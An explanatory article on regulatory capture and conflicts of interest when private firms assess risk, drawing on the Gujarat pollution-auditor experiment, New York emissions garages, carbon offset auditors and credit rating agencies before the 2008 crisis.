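# Corporate capture and conflicts of interest in outsourced risk assessment

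## What outsourced risk assessment is and how it can be captured

Outsourced risk assessment is any arrangement in which a public rule relies on a private firm's judgement of how dangerous an activity is. United States law, for example, requires a meat packer to work out for itself where contamination could enter its production line, and a chemical plant to list what could go wrong with its processes. Similar rules cover banks, aircraft, medical devices and building materials. European law requires the largest online platforms to assess their own risks, and both European and American law now require the same of developers of the most capable AI models.

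Sometimes the company that creates a risk assesses it, and sometimes an outside body does so for a fee. Either way, the assessor usually has a financial stake in what it reports, which is a conflict of interest whether or not it distorts the report. Regulatory capture is broader. It occurs when an industry, through its own actions, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Nearly every outsourced assessment involves a conflict of interest, but capture is rarer and much harder to prove.

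### Why regulators rely on firms

Companies usually know more about their own hazards than officials do. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, examined American rules on food, chemical accidents and toxic substances. One federal standard on handling dangerous chemicals governed more than 25,000 sites, and a related rule governed more than 15,000. The number of sites alone explains much of why regulators rely on companies to assess their own risks. Sites also vary within a narrow trade such as fruit juice, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) remarked that no two processors have the same combination of ingredient source, technique and premises.

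Agencies are also short of staff. At the start of the 2000s, the FDA could visit each fish processor only once a year. In about half of those visits, the production line the inspector had picked was not running, so the inspector read paperwork instead. And technology changes faster than written rules. For decades, American meat inspectors had judged carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect microbes, and faster production lines left them less time even for that. A rule that names a particular piece of equipment may soon be out of date, and it gives companies no reason to invent something better.

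Financial regulators need even more contact with firms, because products change quickly and only the firms fully understand them. Pagliari (2012), in *How Can We Mitigate Capture in Financial Regulation?*, calls it a paradox that regulators must stay close to firms to do their work, yet this closeness opens the process to undue influence.

### Four arrangements

Private parties can take on the judgement in four main ways. In self-assessment, a rule requires a company to evaluate the risks it creates, as with the meat packer. Under delegated authority, people who work for the regulated company can approve work on the regulator's behalf. For instance, engineers on Boeing's payroll approve parts of its aircraft designs for the Federal Aviation Administration.

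In other cases the company picks and pays a third-party assessor, such as an outside auditor, certifier or testing laboratory. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. Its recommendation *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012) lists imported food, children's products, medical devices and mobile phones among the goods that third parties assess, generally under contract to the companies they examine. Scott Rafferty, commenting on a draft, noted that it gave only two broad reasons for using them: shifting costs to companies and extending regulators' reach. Coglianese and Lazer add that a specialist that visits many similar plants learns faster than an inspector who sees a few, and that where auditing is voluntary, regulators can take a company's refusal as a sign that it is worth inspecting.

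Lastly, a regulator may write rules that rely on judgements private firms made for other purposes. Bank rules long based the capital a bank needed to hold against a bond partly on the bond's credit rating. A rating agency had sold that rating to the bond's issuer, mainly for investors to use.

Real programmes mix these arrangements. A Massachusetts law requires companies that use toxic chemicals to write their own plans for using less of them, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan.

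### Regulation by planning

Coglianese and Lazer call the general method behind many of these programmes "management-based regulation". A technology-based rule specifies the equipment or steps a company must use. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the company to make a plan. The American food safety rules known as HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points) are an example. The company identifies the hazards at each stage of production, finds the points at which it can remove or reduce them, sets a limit for each point, monitors the limits, corrects any breach and keeps records. It chooses the limits itself, and American regulators do not approve the plan in advance.

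The method suits problems where officials cannot cheaply measure the result and where companies differ too much for one technical rule to fit them all. Chemical accidents meet both conditions, since disasters are too rare to serve as a yearly score. There is some evidence that planning works on its own, too. Massachusetts does not oblige companies to carry out their toxics plans, yet in one survey about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. (The companies were reporting on themselves, and a small project counted as well as a large one.)

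An honest risk assessment can be expensive for the company that makes it. Coglianese and Lazer give roughly this example. A company sees a 10% chance that a review of its operations will turn up a change that saves it $1 million, so the review is worth $100,000 to it. If there is also a 10% chance that the review will turn up a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the company to spend $2 million on it, the review's expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the company is better off not doing it. If a separate rule compels the review, the company still gains by leaving that finding out. The hazards that only the company has the expertise to uncover are often the easiest for it to hide.

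In *Management-Based Regulation* (2001), an earlier version of the paper, Coglianese and Lazer wrote that the legal consequence of the approach is to move policy discretion from the regulator to the regulated company. Industry influence over regulators is a greater concern when the industry already exercises part of the regulator's discretion.

### Theories of capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler gave that worry its standard economic form. He argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He listed four things that an industry may want from the state's power to coerce: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products (butter makers would like to suppress margarine), and price-fixing. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines,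 had not let a single new trunk airline start since the board was created in 1938.

Stigler tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were trying to hold off this new competitor. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better, and where railway hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to railways. For four-wheeled trucks, all three factors were statistically significant and together accounted for about half of the variation between states. Stigler allowed for exceptions to the idea, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. The phrase "regulatory capture" came from others, and Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used it in the article.

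Stigler described industries that wanted more regulation because it kept rivals out. Companies that assess their own risks more often stand to gain from weaker checks. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the term corrosive capture for cases where organised firms make a rule less strict, in its wording or its enforcement, than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. The kind of capture Stigler described still occurs. His colleague Sam Peltzman observes that even rules with real safety benefits can favour large firms (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Established drug makers can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective more easily than small innovators can, and the cost of the 2010 banking reforms led many small American banks to leave the business. A demanding duty to assess risks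 could also favour large firms.

Carpenter and Moss mainly want to stop people from crying capture too readily. They would accept the charge only when the accuser has shown that:

- there is a stated account of the public interest, one that argument or evidence could prove wrong;
- policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- the industry intended the move and acted for it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

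Evidence of a motive or a benefit does not satisfy the third condition. Any regulation shifts income from some people to others, so someone always benefits. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it contains one interested man's prediction. They find the third condition hard to establish even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which comes closer than perhaps any other American agency to meeting all the conditions.

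They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a rule's benefit, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. The distinction matters for outsourced assessment because a biased audit may still catch some violations, so it may be reasonable to fix the audit rather than abolish it.

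Carpenter and Moss admit that the standard may miss real cases of capture, since lobbying leaves incomplete records and people can dispute what the public interest is. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging outcomes against the purpose of the statute, which at least gives investigators a text to work from. Pagliari reports that the legal scholar Lawrence Baxter would instead ask whether one sector has gained more influence than the system's designers envisaged.

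Influence can also work without a bargain. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how, before 2007, American bank regulators repeatedly chose the policies that banks preferred. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission let the large investment banks calculate their required capital with their own internal models. Kwak argues that this happened because regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. He calls this cultural capture. In 2010, when staff of the new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank, an executive mistook a stranger for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The stranger replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the bank's regulator.

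Kwak supports the mechanism with laboratory and field experiments. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of others. None of the experiments he describes at length involved regulators deciding a real case, and he concedes that proof will usually be impossible. Kwak (2016) repeats the concession in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, because regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes and nobody collects data on whose children go to school together. Still, if daily contact shapes a regulator's outlook, it should also shape that of an auditor who works in the client's offices, and even more that of an employee who approves the employer's own designs.

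Reiss (2014) defends close ties between agencies and industry, arguing that they give agencies better information, improve compliance and prevent unintended consequences, and that adversarial relationships have drawbacks too. For *Corrupt or Collaborative?*, Cherry and Dannhauser (2016) interviewed regulators, chief executives, compliance officers and risk officers in finance. Most thought that the press had exaggerated capture and that more contact produced better rules. The interviewees were well informed, but a captured system would suit them, and on Kwak's account they would be the least likely to notice it. Their testimony is therefore better evidence that contact is useful than that capture is absent.

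In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) argues that society expects more of audits than they can deliver, and that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine, often with damaging results. On this view, an audit can fail without bribery or lobbying. The auditor checks the documents the company produces, but the underlying danger may be little changed. A related idea, which scholars have applied to large online platforms, is legal endogeneity, in which companies' own compliance procedures gradually become what the law means. In *The audit society – second thoughts*, Power (2000) accepted that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support, including the claim that the growth of auditing was more than a British phenomenon. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) answers critics with a model of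 how the audit trail itself shapes an organisation. The claim that audits are rituals is best treated as a hypothesis to test case by case.

### Capture, conflict of interest and lack of capacity

Suppose a certifier passes a factory that then poisons a river. We can't tell from the pollution alone what went wrong. A conflict of interest may have led the certifier to go easy on a paying client. The certifier may have lacked the time or skill to find the fault. Or the factory owners may have lobbied years earlier for a rule that let them choose their certifiers, knowing it would protect them at the public's expense, which would be capture.

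Conflicts of interest, lack of capacity and capture leave different traces. A conflict of interest is visible in the contract before anything goes wrong. Lack of capacity shows in training records, hours spent on site, and whether the assessor also fails when it has no stake in the result. Capture shows, if at all, in the history of who asked for the rule, what they wanted and what changed.

American meat inspection in the early 2000s is a fairly clear case of a regulator lacking capacity. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every plant, every day. A congressional watchdog's report, which Coglianese and Lazer discuss, found that these inspectors could judge whether a plant was following its HACCP (food safety) plan but not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.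 More microbiologists would have helped, but banning gifts or later jobs in the industry would not have.

Mistakes that consistently favour the company don't reliably distinguish conflicted assessors from incompetent ones. An agency without the staff to do its own analysis relies on the company's, so its errors lean towards the company even if every official is honest. Companies can also cause this reliance deliberately. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who describes interest groups flooding agencies with more complex information than they can process. In that case the industry has worsened the agency's lack of capacity, which makes incapacity hard to distinguish from capture.

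### When leniency pays

A small model makes the conflict of interest easier to reason about. It is an illustration, with invented numbers.

An assessor earns a fee *F* from a client each year and expects to keep the client for *T* more years. A harsh report loses the client with probability *q*, so on average harshness costs the assessor *qFT*. A lenient report keeps the client, but with probability *p* somebody exposes it, at a cost *L* to the assessor in damages, fines and lost business. On average leniency therefore costs *pL*, and it pays when

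*qFT* > *pL*.

If an assessor earns 1 million a year with five years left on the contract, and a strict report carries a 40% chance of dismissal (*q*), strictness has an expected cost of 0.4 × 1 million × 5, or 2 million. If leniency has a 2% chance of being exposed and exposure costs 50 million, the expected cost of leniency is only 1 million, so the assessor gains by being lenient. At a 10% chance of exposure, leniency costs 5 million and the assessor gains by being strict. The two costs are equal at 4%. If the client can no longer dismiss the assessor, *q* is zero and strictness costs nothing, so the assessor gains by being strict even when the chance of exposure is only 2%. This is the reasoning behind changing who picks and pays the assessor, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

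The inequality leaves out harm to the public, because *L* counts only the assessor's own losses, which cannot exceed its assets. If a small certifier with 10 million in assets faces the same 10% chance of exposure, its expected loss from leniency is at most 1 million, so leniency is profitable again, however much damage it does to others. Coglianese and Lazer reason similarly that how well penalties deter companies depends only on the chance of detection multiplied by the consequences.

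The model leaves out a good deal. Many assessors are honest even when it loses them money. Some clients want a strict assessor because their customers trust its mark, so *q* is low for them. But a harsh report on one client may frighten off others, and then harshness costs the assessor more than *qFT*. With some relabelling, the inequality also covers employees with delegated authority and companies assessing themselves. For employees, *F* is a salary or a promotion. For companies, the left-hand side is the cost of delaying or redesigning a product, which can be far larger than any audit fee.

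### Four questions for any case

1. Who chooses and pays the assessor? The answer largely settles *q* and *F*. A company that can replace its assessor at will has a hold over it even if it never threatens to use it.

2. What standard does the assessor apply? A compliance audit checks whether a company did what its own plan or the rule says. An adequacy assessment judges whether the plan, if followed, would keep the risk acceptably low. The meat inspectors could do a compliance audit and not an adequacy assessment, and a plant with a poor plan could pass every compliance audit.

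3. Who checks the assessor? Without a regulator, a court, a rival or a journalist able to repeat the work or see the evidence, *p* is close to zero and the size of the penalty hardly matters.

4. Who bears the loss if the assessment is wrong? It may fall on the assessor, on the company, or on passengers, patients, tenants and taxpayers who had no say in choosing either.

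## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

To show that a conflict of interest distorts an assessor's reports, researchers need to know what accurate reports would have contained. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Four economists working with the pollution regulator had independent teams re-measure the same chimneys and waste pipes that paid auditors had reported on. For half of the plants, they also changed who chose and paid the auditor.

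### The old system

In 1995 farmers took Gujarat's government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court ordered outside audits of plants with a high potential to pollute, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which funds evaluations of development policy, including the Gujarat experiment. The audits supplemented inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which had about 20,000 plants to monitor.

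Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. A team of four visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's water and air pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The safeguards were strict on paper. Teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing a false report could lose its certificate.

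Low prices may explain why nobody involved trusted the reports. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800) to carry out. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2012), a draft of the paper, adds that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business to concentrate on consulting. The board considered the reports unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Companies then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board did not follow them up, but they lost.

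### Four changes at once

The trial covered all 473 plants eligible for audit by private firms in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 at random to follow new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed under the existing rules.

Under the new rules, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers assigned to it at random. The researchers set the auditor's fee in advance at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit, and the money came from a central pool raised for the study. More auditors applied than the trial could use.

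Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. They measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods. Auditors knew their readings might be checked, but in the first year the researchers stated no penalty for a bad result.

In the second year the researchers began tying auditors' pay to accuracy. For each pollutant they took the difference between the auditor's reading and the college's reading and divided it by the standard deviation of that pollutant's readings. They averaged these results into one score for each auditor. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

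### Reported and actual pollution

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

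Duflo and colleagues considered two explanations for the auditors' figures that would clear the auditors. Plants might clean up just enough to comply, or industry might have captured the standard, so that the limit was set where most plants could just meet it. In either case the colleges' re-measured readings would also bunch below the limit, and they did not. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which is consistent with some auditors writing down a safe figure without measuring anything.

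Across all the water and air pollutants, the regression estimates in the paper imply roughly these shares of readings within the legal limit near the end of the second year:

| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
| Independent re-measurement | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Differences between audit firms can't easily explain this, because some firms (nine in the first year and 15 in the second) worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at a plant that had hired it directly. The within-firm comparison of the gap between reported and re-measured pollution is less certain, because far fewer readings were re-measured.

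About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured the plants' actual emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. For scale, the standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, was 203 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment. A drop of 0.21 standard deviations in that pollutant would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

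Almost all of the average reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limit hardly moved, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. They probably cleaned up because, once audits were honest, only they were likely to face severe penalties from the board. When the board's inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were threats of closure or orders to cut off a utility such as electricity, compared with more than 70% for readings above ten times the limit.

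The estimate also depends partly on a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the average fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue for keeping the extreme readings because those plants had records of violations and high levels in other samples. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, but leaves out the weak result for air.

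### Which change did the work

The researchers introduced the changes together and had too few plants to test each one separately. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the combined changes work, but much weaker evidence about the effect of changing only who pays the auditor.

Reported pollution at plants under the new rules drifted down through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. Reported pollution at the other plants stayed flat. But every auditor in the scheme got the new pay terms at the same time, so something else that happened then could in principle explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that a recent re-measurement made an audit firm more accurate at its other plants.

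For the rest, Duflo and colleagues rely on economic reasoning. If auditors get a generous fixed fee and nobody checks their work, they can keep the money and write the same false report, or take a side payment from the plant. If colleges re-measure but plants still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency still win business. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. In the payoff model introduced earlier, assignment removes the client's power to dismiss a strict auditor, and re-measurement makes a lenient one more likely to be caught.

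### After the trial

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012. Because a court had ordered the audits, the High Court also had to agree, and the changes took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. According to J-PAL, neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits whom.

The board did not adopt on-site re-measurement. As of 2019 its officials were still checking the reports themselves, and a former official told 3ie that the board had taken up the practicable suggestions and kept the others for later. Nobody gave a reason, though 3ie suggests that money, staff or the influence of existing auditors may have played a part. Gujarat's system thus stops plants from choosing their own auditors but lacks the re-measurement that catches false readings, which by the economists' reasoning leaves room for side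 payments. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives any measurement of audit accuracy since 2015, so the 80% fall in false reports is known only from the trial.

The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the Gujarat model, but by 2019 neither had changed its rules, and companies there certified their own compliance once a year. In August 2025, India's environment ministry issued national audit rules. The rules assign registered auditors at random, according to TaxTMI, an Indian legal information site. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary in Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

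### Garages and factories

Researchers have found similar patterns among other paid inspectors, though without an experiment. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions, and most of them also do repairs, so a satisfied customer may be worth thousands of dollars a year. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed about 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Each additional competitor increased leniency, up to about the sixth. New garages, which had few customers yet, were the most likely to respond to competition with leniency.

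Bennett and colleagues could not re-test the cars, so they infer leniency from pass rates. They argue that differences between vehicles are very unlikely to explain the pattern, partly because it was stronger for cars given the older tailpipe test, which is easiest to fake because a mechanic can test a cleaner car instead. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, a separate study of vehicle tests, Pierce and Snyder found the same kind of break at the legal limit as in Gujarat. When the state tightened its standard, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

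The Gujarat trial left open whether a fixed fee is enough without assigning the auditor. It evidently was not enough for New York's garages, where the price of a test was fixed but customers could still choose the tester, and garages competed on leniency instead.

Large brands check whether their suppliers follow codes of conduct on matters such as working conditions, and either the brand or the factory may pay for the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid, when someone on the team had been to that supplier before, when the team was less experienced or less trained, and when it was all male. Without a second inspection to check the audits, it's hard to be sure why. A factory that pays for its own audit may be better run, and one that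 has been visited before may have fixed the problems found earlier. But an auditor's training and sex should not affect conditions at the factory, so those two results at least suggest that part of the variation comes from the auditors.

### Carbon offsets

A carbon offset is a credit for emissions that a project has supposedly avoided or removed, which a buyer can count against its own emissions. The project's developer usually picks and pays the auditor that checks the claim. Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese reviewed 95 projects that other researchers and journalists had already found to overstate their credits. All were registered with Verra, the largest registry. *Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) reports that 21 of Verra's 33 approved auditors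 had worked on at least one of them.

Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that the review picked projects because they were bad, and that these 95 are under 4% of the projects Verra has registered. It adds that four auditors carried out most of the flawed validations, and that in some cases prosecutors allege fraud by the developer. The objection about selection is fair, because a sample of failures can't give a failure rate. The review also had no comparison group of auditors paid in some other way. But the two counts of auditors are compatible, since four may have carried out most of the flawed validations while 17 others also missed something.

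Verra also defends having the party seeking certification pay for the audit, which it says is typical, and asks "Who else would?" Under an arrangement like Gujarat's, a developer could pay a set fee for an auditor it did not choose. Verra argues more convincingly that offset projects differ too much for anyone to set the fee in advance. By contrast, about nine in ten of the plants in the Gujarat trial were textile factories, and their auditors all measured the same short list of pollutants.

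The industry has so far favoured smaller changes. ICVCM, a standards body for the offset market, convened a working group that included auditors and project developers. In the *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026), the group recommended clearer rules on prohibited relationships, fee arrangements and repeat work for the same client. Some members thought that other ways of contracting and paying auditors might help, but the group recorded this as an observation, not a recommendation.

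### Where the remedy applies

The Gujarat remedy depended on several conditions that many outsourced assessments lack. Auditors reported a physical quantity that had a legal limit and that a second team could measure again within days. They did not have to judge whether a plant's plans were adequate. The regulator could also punish violations the audits revealed, and plants did not clean up where it rarely did so.

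Carbon offsets fail the first condition. A credit is worth something only if the project would not have happened without the money and the carbon stays out of the air. Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets* quotes Giles and Coglianese as writing that no quantitative measurement can demonstrate either. Assigning auditors at random would still remove the client's power over them. But a second auditor could only offer another opinion, and paying auditors for agreeing with it might teach them to guess what their colleagues would say.

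Duflo and colleagues are cautious about other fields too. They measured only two years and note that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Where an assessor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing, they suggest assignments of more than a year. Proposals to assign credit rating agencies to bonds apply the same idea, but whether a rating was accurate may not be clear until the borrower defaults years later.

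## Credit rating agencies and the mortgage crisis

A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay. Before 2007, American financial rules relied heavily on these forecasts, and bond sellers paid for them.

### How ratings entered the rules

In 1909 John Moody published a book that sorted most listed American railway bonds into letter grades, based largely on public information. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that yields rose on bonds that Moody graded lower than their market prices implied, so investors took the grades seriously before any regulatory rule referred to them.

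Bank supervisors began to use ratings in the 1930s, when they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses before creditors do) against bonds with high grades from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The SEC gave that status to Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch without defining it in the rule, and few newcomers obtained it over the next 25 years. Stigler listed control over the entry of rivals among the things an industry may want from the state, though it doesn't follow that the agencies asked for it.

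In a 2001 rule, bank regulators tied some capital requirements to credit ratings. A bank needed $4 of capital to hold $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 to hold $100 of triple-A securities made from the same kind of loans. The rating alone could therefore free $2.40 of capital for every $100 invested.

The rating agencies originally earned their income from investors' subscriptions, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and S&P did so in 1974. The usual explanations are that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying, and that the collapse of the Penn Central railway in 1970 made issuers keen to prove they were financially sound. By 1975, issuers were paying for ratings that helped determine how much capital the buyers of their bonds would need.

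### How a triple-A tranche is made

A triple-A grade means the rating agency considers a loss very unlikely. To create triple-A bonds from risky mortgages, a bank puts the loans into a separate legal entity, which sells bonds and repays them from the borrowers' monthly payments. The bonds rank in layers called tranches, and losses reach the lowest tranche first.

In a hypothetical $100 million pool of mortgages, the lowest tranche is $4 million. Above it are a $2 million tranche with a middling BBB rating, $14 million in higher-rated tranches, and an $80 million triple-A tranche at the top. If borrowers default on a tenth of the loans and selling the houses recovers half of what they owed, the pool loses $5 million. That wipes out the lowest tranche and half of the BBB tranche, but investors in the higher tranches are repaid in full. The triple-A tranche loses nothing until the pool has lost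 $20 million, which would take defaults on 40% of the loans at the same recovery rate.

The agency estimates how much the pool could lose in a severe downturn. For a $100 million pool, an estimate of 20% allows a triple-A tranche of $80 million, while 30% allows only $70 million. Triple-A buyers accept the lowest interest, so the issuer earns more when that tranche is larger. In a typical subprime deal, which pooled loans to borrowers with weak credit, 80% to 95% of the money received a triple-A grade.

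The New York Times (2008) followed GSAMP 2006-S5, a deal Goldman Sachs put together in the summer of 2006. The deal held $338 million of second mortgages, mostly to riskier borrowers, and both Moody's and S&P rated the safest slice, of $165 million, triple-A. Eight months later Moody's warned that it might downgrade that slice, and then did.

Bankers also applied the method to the BBB tranches themselves. They bought these tranches from many mortgage deals, pooled them into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), sliced the pool again and obtained triple-A ratings for most of it. The reasoning was that BBB tranches from a hundred different deals would not all fail together. But in the invented pool above, the BBB tranche is intact when losses are 4% and worthless when they reach 6%. A national fall in house prices that pushed every pool's losses to 6% would wipe out all hundred tranches and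 the CDO's triple-A slice with them, while the triple-A tranches of the original deals would lose nothing.

### Shopping and catering

An issuer could show a planned deal to several agencies, learn how large a triple-A tranche each would allow, and hire the most generous one. The others earned little or nothing, and investors never saw their opinions.

Rating shopping, in which an issuer hires the agency with the most favorable estimate, can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose the true loss in a downturn would be 20%, and three agencies estimate 17%, 20% and 23%. Their average is correct, but the issuer hires the agency with the lowest estimate, so the published rating is too optimistic. An agency that keeps losing business this way may relax its own assumptions, which is called rating catering.

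Economists have tested whether issuers shopped for favourable ratings or agencies catered to issuers by loosening their standards. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency, S&P in particular, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. It calls this suggestive evidence of shopping, since a single rating may mean that the other agencies would have been stricter. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that triple-A CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by one, which pure shopping would not predict. It also found that when one agency's assumptions were stricter than its competitor's, that agency tended to adjust its result upwards, as catering would predict. Both practices are possible when issuers can choose their agency, so a second rating offers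 little protection if the second agency is competing for the same client.

Staff at the agencies noticed the pressure. Exhibits from the Senate Homeland Security Committee include an August 2006 email in which an S&P employee complained that colleagues were so beholden to their largest issuers that they had developed "a kind of Stockholm syndrome". A 2003 Moody's email reported that the derivatives team had reached a 96% market share, against a target of 95%. According to Senator Carl Levin's statement for the committee, the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products.

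### The downgrades

Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, found in its final report (2011) that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A over those years. Only six private-sector American companies held that rating in early 2010. In 2006 Moody's gave it to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it eventually downgraded 83% of the ones it rated triple-A that year.

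Benmelech and Dlugosz report that CDOs built from asset-backed securities, mainly mortgage tranches, accounted for 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide. By October 2008, Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion on them, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the rating agencies "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" and concluded that the crisis could not have happened without them. It cited flawed computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, too few staff despite record profits, and a lack of public oversight. Some of these problems are conflicts of interest and some are a lack of capacity. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were later downgraded, but that figure doesn't show how much each problem contributed.

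### Did it matter who paid?

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which lets researchers isolate the effect of issuer payment on ratings. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

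Moody's ratings of the same bonds serve as the benchmark, so a change in the economy or in bond quality cannot easily explain the rise in S&P's ratings. The SEC's 1975 rule, which came soon afterwards, is not an obvious explanation either, since it gave both agencies the same status. S&P also raised its ratings only on bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or that had weaker credit, where the temptation to do so was greater.

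Jiang and colleagues estimate that the average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category, which reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. Their comparison shows that S&P became more generous, but not necessarily less accurate, since its earlier ratings might have been too harsh. This effect is also far too small to explain what happened to CDOs three decades later.

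*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared a top agency's published ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of the agency's main model. The agency frequently allowed a larger triple-A tranche than the model did. These upward adjustments grew over time and were largest where the model allowed the smallest triple-A tranches. Factors that might have justified the adjustments did little to explain them, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The paper also found that 91.2% of the triple-A CDOs rated before April 2007 met only the agency's AA standard, one grade lower.

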